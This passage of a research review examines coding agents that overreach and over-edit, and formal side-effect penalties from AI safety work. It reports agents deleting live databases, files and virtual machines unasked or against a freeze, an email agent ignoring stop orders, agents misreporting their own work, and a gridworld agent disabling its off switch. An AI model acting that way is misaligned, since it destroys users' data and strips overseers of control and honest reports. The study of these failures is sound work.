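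However, the same team's next study reversed the ranking. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran 10,000 tests with the same four harnesses and five models, and agents overreached in 19.51% of them. OpenHands now had the highest average rate, 36.2%, while the other three averaged between 11.2% and 16.1%. The change is plain even for a single model, Sonnet 4.6:

| Harness running Sonnet 4.6 | Rate in *Overeager Coding Agents* | Rate in *SNARE* |
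|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Unlike the earlier test, the new one counted any file that the agent added or deleted unasked, including files the user would have been glad to have. It also used some of each harness's runs on the kinds of scenario that harness had already failed, and it added mild pressure to the prompts. Qu and colleagues describe the results as rates at which they could provoke overreach, which are higher than the rates in normal use.

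*SNARE* attributes 56% of the variation in overreach to the harness, 21% to the model and 23% to the pairing of the two. GLM-5, for instance, overreached in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenHands. Zhang and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the harness. Their three harnesses averaged between 18.1% and 19.7%, while their four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that they gave every harness the same task tools and the same simulated user to consult, whereas the coding studies compared whole products. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate still varied by harness, from about 14% in two of them to 18.9% in Anthropic's.

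The harness can matter a great deal, but these studies do not establish which one is safest. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from testing the exact combination of model and harness they plan to use, on their own kind of work, than from a ranking of models or harnesses. Updates are a reason to test again, since a new model version can behave differently in the same harness.

### What users complain about

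Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes of people pushing back against the agent in their 20,574 real coding sessions. Overreach was involved in 10.2% of these episodes. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.3% and misreported its own work in 22.6%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

The 10.2% probably understates overreach, because some broken constraints are overreach too. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other broken constraints, such as ignoring a request to reuse an existing to-do list, have nothing to do with authority.

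Agents overreached in two main ways. Some changed the code when the developer had only asked a question or requested an explanation. Others were given a narrow task and made wider edits, such as adding infrastructure that nobody had requested. In 39% of the overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted, so many of these agents may have believed they were doing what was asked.

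These percentages are shares of complaints, so they should not be compared with the benchmark rates. About 10% of the 16,118 episodes is roughly 1,640, or about 8 for every 100 sessions. Across all categories, 90.5% of episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit boundary, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

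Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Overreach made up a shrinking share of them, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share. The growing share of false reports is worrying because developers rely on an agent's account of its work to notice overreach. If the shop's agent merges the two parsers but reports only a date fix, the developer may have no reason to object.

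Forum posts cover a wider range of users but are even weaker evidence of frequency. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville et al., 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. It sorted 6,623 failures from these posts into the 23 categories of a taxonomy called MANDATE. In 7.5% of the failures, the agent expanded the task without authorization, and in another 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. Needless requests for permission accounted for only 1.2%, but they may be underreported, because users are more likely to post about a deleted folder than an unnecessary question.

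The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had experienced. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many users had experienced it. Unprompted recall was also unreliable. Asked for an example before seeing any descriptions, only about half of the participants gave a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. The survey was small, with 14 to 17 people judging each category.

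Mittal and colleagues also found that users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. Only 5 of 17 people said an agent of theirs had ever got around a security control, but an agent could easily do that without its user finding out. Complaints and posts leave out overreach that nobody noticed, that the user quietly undid, or that the user was pleased with.

### Incidents and system cards

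The best-known incidents involve the kind of damage that was rare in the coding sessions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a company founder's live database in July 2025. The founder had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent afterwards admitted acting "without permission". Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. They also describe a 2026 case at the company PocketOS, where an agent in the code editor Cursor, running an Anthropic model, erased the live database along with its backup, which was stored on the same volume. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that the deletion took nine seconds.

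A third incident shows that an agent can lose a limit the user stated clearly. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction seems to have been lost when the software condensed the material to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages and continued despite her orders to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it.

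Such cases are more destructive than most overreach, but they show what made the damage possible. Wang and colleagues compared 695 incidents and concluded that a user's ability to see, stop and undo a failure depends on how much the agent may do between check-ins, as well as on the model. A backup stored elsewhere would have made the PocketOS deletion far less serious, even if the agent had behaved the same way.

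OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking actions the user had not asked for, though the absolute rates remained low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case from the card. A user had approved the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The agent could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI recommended that people supervise the model during longer coding jobs.

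According to eWeek, OpenAI's explanation is that the model can become too persistent and assume that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly prohibited it. In the formula, such a model treats A as everything the user has not ruled out. A request to delete machines 1, 2 and 3 does not prohibit deleting machine 5, but no reasonable person would read it as permission to do so. Users would have to list every prohibited action for such a model, which is impossible.

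OpenAI previously relied on extra cautious prompts to stop its models from overwriting users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 not to need these prompts, so the model could work more independently. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but equally good at finishing a task without causing one.

Soon after the release, several developers said that the model had deleted important files or whole databases without their consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the organization's database of AI incidents, summarizes their accounts, which are self-reported and don't show how common such losses were. One of the developers told reporters that he had been running the model in full-access mode, which let it act directly on his computer.

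## Edits the task did not need

An edit is unneeded if the task would still succeed without it, and it is overreach if the agent lacked permission to make it. An edit can be one without being the other. Suppose the shop's developer asks for the date fix and adds "put in any checks you like". A check that rejects dates before 1900 is then permitted but unneeded, because the importer reads 03/04/2026 correctly without it. Or suppose the developer has told the agent to leave the shared settings file alone, and the wrong date order comes from that file. Changing the file would be overreach, even though nothing else would fix the bug.

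### Testing a patch block by block

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, look for unneeded edits by taking finished patches apart. They split each patch into blocks, where a block is a stretch of changed lines in one file, or a whole new file. They undo one block, leave the others in place and rerun the task's tests. If a test now fails, the block was needed. The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity precision, or NP. Let S be the patched code, S⊖u the same code with block u undone, and O a function that equals 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. For a patch of n blocks,

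NP = (1/n) × Σ [1 − O(S⊖u)].

Suppose the shop wants a setting for each customer's date order, and the agent's patch has eight blocks. Undoing any one of seven blocks makes a test fail. The eighth only renames a variable, and the tests pass without it. The patch's necessity precision is 7/8, or 0.875.

Undoing blocks one at a time gives the wrong answer when two blocks do the same job. Suppose the importer crashes on invoices with no date. The agent adds a guard in the importer that skips empty dates, and another in the parser that returns nothing for empty text. If either guard is undone, the other still prevents the crash, so both count as unneeded. A patch made up of these two guards scores 0, although it needs one of them to prevent the crash.

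The score can also count unneeded edits as needed. If an agent adds a pointless helper function and a line that calls it, removing only the function crashes the program, and removing only the call might too. Both blocks then count as needed, although the fix would work with both removed. A score of 1 therefore means only that no block can be removed on its own.

The full method, Delta Residue Attribution, also traces each block to the step at which the agent wrote it. It replays the agent's edits in order and keeps only runs where the replay reproduces the submitted patch exactly. Simple rules and an AI judge then label the steps as debugging, fixing or cleaning up. In the paper's example, a function should return nothing when it receives an empty date. The agent adds a type check and a log message while investigating, writes the fix, and then renames a variable. Only the fix is needed, so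 the patch scores 1/4, and two of the three unneeded blocks come from debugging.

### What 18 models left in their patches

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But the developer's count excludes tests, so any tests an agent writes raise its ratio. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting the rest.

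The method can't grade the tests that agents add, because the benchmark resets test files before scoring. To see whether these tests were useful, the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. They also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, so a reviewer might well want to keep the agents' tests.

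For code, agents' patches had an average necessity precision of 0.887, against 0.864 for developers' patches. Eleven models left less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, while Claude left 0.34.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This average gives every patch equal weight, and a patch with a single code block counts as fully needed by definition. Pooling all the blocks gives higher figures, about 26% unneeded for agents and 33% for developers.

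Reviewers can't safely skip the unneeded code. An AI model wrote short scripts that called it, and the researchers ran them with and without each unneeded block. In 89% of cases the block changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on some nearby input.

DeepSWE's tasks are mostly new features, and the patches had about six times as many blocks. Code made up 58% of the extra edits there, and tests only 26%. Agents scored 0.797 and developers 0.785. No model was clearly better than the developers, and two were clearly worse. Models that solved more of the tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (rank correlation −0.59). There was no such pattern on SWE-bench Verified (−0.10).

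The comparison with developers depends on the oracle, the check that decides whether a block was needed. Tests overlook much of what developers care about, which is probably why so many of the developers' own blocks seemed unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore ran their scripts on the developer's version of the code too, and tried two other definitions on SWE-bench Verified:

| A block is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
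|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a test fail, or undoes a change in behavior that the developer also made | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behavior at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The middle definition reverses the result, from 2.3 percentage points in the agents' favor to 4.5 points against them. But it favors developers by design, because a developer's block always matches the developer's own behavior, while an agent gets credit only for making the same choice. The last definition treats both alike but also gives credit for behavior that nobody requested. The data therefore don't show whether agents or developers write more unneeded code. The clearest candidates for unneeded code are the 45% of the agents' tested blocks that changed behavior the developer had left alone.

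Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks were left over from debugging, fewer than the researchers had predicted before the study. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix itself, so deleting scratch files and print statements would remove very little of the unneeded code.

### Why studies of patch size found more excess

Other researchers have concluded from the size of agents' patches that agents edit too much. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined successful patches from 28 repair systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All 28 systems changed more lines than developers did, and the median system changed 122% more. The median patch also added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code.

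A 122% increase makes a patch about 2.2 times the size of the developer's, close to the 2.33 times in the later study, but the two figures seem to have different causes. Extra tests and scripts explain the extreme cases in Luo and colleagues' data. The most verbose system changed about 150 times as many lines as developers did, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained extra tests or scripts. The median system had them in only 7 patches, so they can't explain the typical difference in size.

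Part of the difference probably comes from how the ratios were calculated. Luo and colleagues compared the size of each patch with the developer's and averaged the ratios, whereas Goel and colleagues' ratio for code compares total lines. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines in one task and 40 in another, while an agent changes 10 and 30. The ratios are 5 and 0.75, which average 2.9, so the agent seems to write nearly three times as much, even though it changed 40 lines in total and the developer changed 42. Averaging ratios gives great weight to tiny fixes, because a few extra lines can multiply their size. The systems were also older and used many different harnesses.

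Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 correct Python functions, which averaged about ten lines, so they knew the smallest repair exactly. They measured excess as the share of the code that the model changed minus the share that the smallest repair would change. In one task with a single wrong line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and handling for missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

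Among 530 correct but heavily rewritten repairs, 64% added broad defensive checks and 63% solved the whole problem again instead of repairing the existing code. More worryingly, 35% changed what the function returned or how it affected other data. A person who reviewed 100 such repairs found unnecessary edits in 82% of the cases they could decide.

Necessity precision can miss this kind of excess because it counts a continuous block of changes as needed if any line in it is needed. An agent that rewrites a 60-line function to repair one line could therefore score 1. The findings are compatible if agents mostly edit the right places but sometimes rewrite too much there. On realistic tasks, this doesn't seem to make their code longer than developers' overall, since the median ratio for code was 0.86.

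The two size studies also differ on whether instructions help. Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", and average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, while the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small produced patches about as large as those from other systems. But Luo and colleagues compared different systems, whereas Zhu and colleagues ran the same models with and without the request. Adding the request takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, at least for small repairs.

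### Trimming a finished patch

An agent can also look for unneeded code after it has finished. Goel and colleagues tried two ways to do this without the benchmark's hidden tests. In a self-audit, a model is given the patch and the original request and drops every change it can't justify. In pruning, a program undoes each block of the patch in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. The researchers judged the results by the middle definition in the table above.

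| Method | Share of unneeded blocks removed | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| Pruning | 67% | 46% | 89% |

Pruning worked only for the 2,495 patches with suitable tests, and more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of those mistakes involved behavior that neither set of tests checked. Pruning broke one working patch in nine, which is a lot of damage to accept for tidier code, so the self-audit looks like the better default. Stopping when the agent's tests first passed achieved almost nothing, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code.

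Luo and colleagues trained a small model, RECAP, to rewrite long patches as short ones. Across four repair systems, it cut the average excess length over developers' patches from 242% to 4%, and in almost every setting the systems solved at least as many tasks as before. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger general model, shortened the patches instead, each system lost 29 to 44 solved tasks. Other researchers train models to prefer small edits.

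### Refactoring mixed into a fix

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does, such as by merging the shop's two date parsers. A refactoring is tangled when it comes in the same patch as a bug fix or a new feature. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked an agent to remove three lines of dead code, and the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files.

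Tian and colleagues found that agents mixed refactoring into their fixes less often than developers did. They compared 3,691 agent patches with 128 human ones for the same Java issues. Tangled refactorings appeared in 21.4% of the agents' patches and 36.7% of the developers'. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and developers 1.75. In a quarter of the comparisons only the developer had refactored, and in about a tenth only the agent had.

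When agents refactored, their patches were less likely to compile, even after adjusting for task difficulty and patch size. Refactoring in general had no significant link to solving the issue. Changes to whole Java methods were associated with less success at both compiling and solving the issue, while removing code was associated with more.

These results don't prove that developers refactor more safely than agents. Projects had already accepted the human patches, so the comparison left out developers' failed attempts. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the risk appears partly avoidable. A tool that removed or repaired doubtful refactorings raised the share of patches that compiled from 19% to 38% and fixed 2.8% of the previously unresolved issues.

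### Changes that are too narrow

An agent can also change too little, or make a small change in the wrong place. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 tasks that none of them solved, although the human fix for each changed no more than ten lines in one file. The best agents located the right file every time. In 10 of the 12 tasks, they treated a symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

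One of these tasks was to fix a bug in the charting library matplotlib. On some high-resolution screens, the library doubles a chart's resolution for display. It was saving the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the chart, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent tried to prevent the doubling and edited four display files. The developer let the doubling happen and changed three lines so that the library saved the original value.

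Some of the 12 failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI's audit found tests for things that were not in the task description. Newer models may also do better. But the chart example shows that a fix for a symptom can be longer than a fix for the cause. Goel and colleagues graded only successful patches, so their scores leave out such failures.

Asking other agents to review a patch can prevent unneeded edits or cause them. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer and a critic argue over the main agent's work before it makes changes. In one task, clearing a chart wiped out settings that hid some of its labels. Two other methods restored the settings afterwards, in patches of 45 and 50 lines, and both failed. With the reviewer and critic, the agent prevented the loss in about 20 lines and passed. In another task, the reviewer raised a situation that the request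 didn't cover. The agent added code for it and failed with a 32-line patch, while a single agent had passed with 24 lines.

Copying code is another way of changing too little. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski tested agents on 20 programming problems that grow in stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function for reading numbers. The next stage also had to allow an unknown value, X, so the agent copied the function and made small changes. It never merged the two versions, even as the program grew from 627 lines to 5,204. Nearly a quarter of the code written by another model, GLM-4.7, was duplicated.

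Necessity precision would not detect duplicated code. Each copy does a job that some test checks, so removing it makes a test fail, and a program full of copies can score 1. If the copied code has a fault, someone later has to correct it in every copy. The shop's second date parser could easily have started as a copy.

### Is the smallest change the right standard?

Tests alone can't show what a good patch should contain, and Goel and colleagues didn't have people judge their blocks. The maintainers in METR's study judged whole patches and would not have merged about half of those that passed the tests. METR had removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so neither problem can explain the rejections. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only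 on code quality.

That category covered more than verbose code, so the study doesn't show how many patches the maintainers rejected for unneeded edits. Cutting lines would not have helped the patches that failed to solve the problem.

Robert C. Martin, who writes about software practice, offers a rival standard in O'Reilly's *The Boy Scout Rule*. He wants programmers to leave each piece of code a little better than they found it, improving at least one thing besides their own change. If everyone did this, he argues, software would get better as it grew instead of steadily decaying.

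Developers seem to work somewhat like this, since they often refactor during a fix. The growing programs in Orlanski's tests also show what can happen when an agent does only the immediate job. A rule that always favors the smallest patch would encourage the copying seen in those programs.

Martin's rule suits a person who knows the code and will have to work with the result. An agent may know only the files it has just read. If it makes an extra improvement in every session, its reviewers could have hundreds to check. Something is also nearly always left to improve, so an agent following the rule has no clear point at which to stop.

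A better standard is to make the smallest change that fixes the cause and put any further improvement in a separate patch. Fixing the cause may require refactoring. For example, an agent that has to add the same new date format to both of the shop's parsers has a good reason to merge them first. An agent asked to correct one line could fix the importer and propose the merge separately. The developer can then accept the fix today and check who relies on the monthly reports before deciding on the merge.

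## Side effects, and what counts as doing nothing

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require, such as an extra edit, a deleted file, a canceled job or a sent email. Researchers tried to write a general penalty for side effects years before coding agents came into use, and found that it depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. How they define doing nothing also determines whether an agent is penalized for leaving a problem unfixed.

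### A reward for one goal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and an intact vase earns it nothing. A designer who thinks of this can add a penalty for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

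The robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying things out and adjusting its behavior to collect more reward. A reward for one goal gives no weight to anything else, so the robot may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain. Similarly, the shop developer's request to fix the date bug did not mention keeping the old credentials file. A language model can guess much of what the developer left out because it has learned from human writing, but a robot trained only on its reward has no basis for such guesses.

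Instead of listing accidents, a designer can charge the agent for change in general:

total reward = r(s, a) − λ × d(s′; b)

Here s is the state of the world before the agent acts, a is the action, s′ is the resulting state, and r is the reward for the task. d measures how far s′ deviates from the baseline state b, and λ (zero or more) sets the strength of the penalty for deviating.

A penalty on side effects is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but a robot can walk around the vase, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out both, whereas a penalty with a suitable weight λ outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

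### Measuring a deviation

The obvious measure of change, the number of differences between two states, depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing. Later researchers therefore measured what the agent could still bring about after the change.

Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

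R(x, y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and max means that the agent takes the best possible course. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. With γ = 1, R is simply the best chance of ever getting there. Three measures of deviation build on this idea:

- **Unreachability** is 1 − R(s′, b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline.
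- **Relative reachability** is (1/n) × Σ max(R(b, y) − R(s′, y), 0), summed over all n possible states y. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.
- **Attainable utility** is (1/m) × Σ |V_g(b) − V_g(s′)|, summed over m auxiliary goals g. V_g(x) is the most reward the agent could earn from state x if g were its only goal.

A small room shows how they differ.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
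|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | empty | vase | empty | empty |
| Bottom row | robot | vase | vase | goal |

The robot moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and breaks any vase it steps on. It earns 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. Every route breaks at least one of the three vases. The bottom row takes 3 steps and breaks two, while the top row takes 5 steps and breaks one. Without a penalty for side effects, the robot takes the bottom row because it scores 17 points there, compared with 15 on the top row.

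The baseline is the room with every vase intact, and states differ only in which of the three vases are broken. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, all reachable from the baseline. The bottom route breaks two vases for good, which leaves 2 states reachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 6/8. The top route breaks one vase, which leaves 4 states reachable, so the penalty is 4/8. For attainable utility, there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point for putting flowers in a particular vase. The bottom route makes two of these goals unattainable, and the top route makes one unattainable. The table applies the penalty once, on arrival, with γ = 1 and λ = 12.

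| Measure | Deviation, bottom route | Deviation, top route | Total, bottom route | Total, top route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | 17 − 12 = 5 | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Relative reachability | 0.75 | 0.5 | 17 − 9 = 8 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Attainable utility | 0.67 | 0.33 | 17 − 8 = 9 | 15 − 4 = 11 |

Unreachability gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the second vase, because one broken vase already makes the baseline unreachable. The other two measures make the detour worthwhile. Under relative reachability, the robot takes the bottom row if the penalty weight λ is below 8, and if λ is above 30 it does best to stand still and never reach the goal.

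Krakovna and colleagues found the same weakness in a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds. The agent has to push a box out of its way and may leave it in a corner, where nobody can move it again. With the unreachability measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline the researchers used. With the other two measures, it took a slightly longer path and kept the box movable.

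Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which compares acting with not acting. Q_g(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could earn for goal g after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

r(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_g(s, a) − Q_g(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_g(s, ∅).

Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty comparable when the auxiliary goals' rewards are in different units. The goals do not have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box test. Their explanation is that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to specify.

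### Two conveyor belts

Nothing in the room of vases moves except the robot, so it hardly matters whether the baseline is the room as it was or the room as it would have been. In a world where other things happen, the two come apart. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start** is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
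- **Inaction from the present step**, or stepwise inaction, is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now and then skipped its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested them on two conveyor belts. The first is in a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves toward a customer who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, an eaten dish counted as an irreversible change, so the agent took the sushi off the belt. The researchers call this interference.

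The second belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. When the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the vase ends up broken in that baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. Undoing its own work like this to bring the world closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

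The table gives the results for relative reachability with a discount. The last column follows from the definitions.

| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt | Does the agent pay if it lets something break that would have broken anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's sushi | Rescues the vase | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | No |
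| Inaction from the present step | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase | No |

The shop's agent could make either mistake. Suppose a colleague merges a change to the shipping code while the agent is fixing the date bug. If the agent were penalized for every difference from the starting state, it would have a reason to revert the colleague's change. If it were instead penalized for differences from how the shop would be had it never acted, it would have a reason to put the date bug back after receiving its reward for fixing it.

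Neither inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to repair a problem outside its task. If the agent leaves the image library alone and someone exploits the security hole a month later, the penalty is zero, because the same thing would have happened without the agent. Upgrading the library changes what the code can do, so it may incur a penalty. Using the starting state as the baseline is a little better, because it gives the agent a reason to prevent things from getting worse during the task. But the hole was already there when the agent arrived, so leaving it open doesn't count as a deviation.

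Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause them, so they are not its side effects. This is a reasonable definition of a side effect, but it makes a side-effect penalty a poor guide to what an agent should repair. Any reason to fix the library has to come from the task or from what the developer would want.

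### When doing nothing causes harm

The stepwise baseline did well on both belts, but it can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, very little has changed one step later, and by the time the vase lands, the baseline already includes the breakage. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent predict what would happen over several further steps of inaction, with and without its latest action, and compare the outcomes.

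Krakovna and colleagues show in the 2020 paper that these predictions can still fail. In their example, an agent must open the door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty instead compares outcomes with inaction from the start, closing the door avoids a penalty. An agent that pauses the shop's nightly backup to test the importer is in the same position, and it certainly should restart the backup.

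An agent should sometimes undo its own work. It should restart the backup, which it paused only to make the fix, but it should not restore the date bug, because removing that bug was its task. The researchers suggest comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and rewarding a lasting state instead of an event. If the agent receives its reward only while the importer reads dates correctly, it gains nothing by putting the bug back.

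It is also unclear what inaction means when an agent is in the middle of a task. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box does not become harmless by suddenly stopping. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If that crash is the baseline, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but it is hard to define ordinary good conduct in a way that works for every task.

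Being switched off raises a similar difficulty. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty that counts only losses does not discourage it. The full method penalizes gains as well as losses and looks several steps ahead. It was the only one of seven variants to pass all five tests, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

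Inaction could also mean that nobody ever switched the agent on. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use this baseline for a far more powerful AI, which might otherwise take over the world's resources to pursue a goal such as making paperclips. The AI's utility is U = u − μR, where u is the value of the task, R measures impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so a large enough impact outweighs any success at the task.

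The difficulty is that everything an AI does changes something. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes differently after eating apricots instead of biscuits and so decides a close election. They do not want to count this as a high impact, because any small event could have had the same result and nobody could have predicted it. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible combination of values for all these facts, and X means that the AI was switched on, then

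R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where the maximum runs over all combinations. An AI that took over the world would shift many of these probabilities, while one that made breakfast would shift hardly any. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed such proposals and concluded that a formal definition of low impact remains elusive.

### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a reason for penalizing side effects in the first place, which is that people may want something else done in the same place later. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

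extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and V_i(s) is how well the agent could do that task starting from state s. β sets the importance of future tasks. D is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, since the current task might end at any step.

On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere again. A future task might involve the sushi, so the agent takes it before the customer can eat it. To prevent this, the agent gets credit only for future tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. Suppose task i takes n steps from the agent's actual state and n′ steps from the baseline state. In a deterministic environment, V_i becomes the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. If the customer would have eaten the sushi in the baseline, γ^n′ is zero, and the agent gains nothing by taking it.

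In the exact version, the agent avoided both interference and side effects in every small world the researchers could compute. A neural network that estimated the values for larger worlds was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04.

### The present state as evidence of what people want

Another argument for leaving things as they are is that the current state of the world may already reflect human preferences. Amodei and colleagues therefore expect side effects to be harmful on average. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a method. In its example, a robot enters a room where a woman called Alice has been living and finds an unbroken vase in the middle. Vases break easily, so Alice must have walked around it, presumably because she wanted it intact.

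The robot considers different sets of preferences θ that Alice might have had. It looks for the θ that maximizes

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(h | θ),

where s₀ is the room as the robot finds it and the sum runs over every history h that could have led to it. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and the reward for its task.

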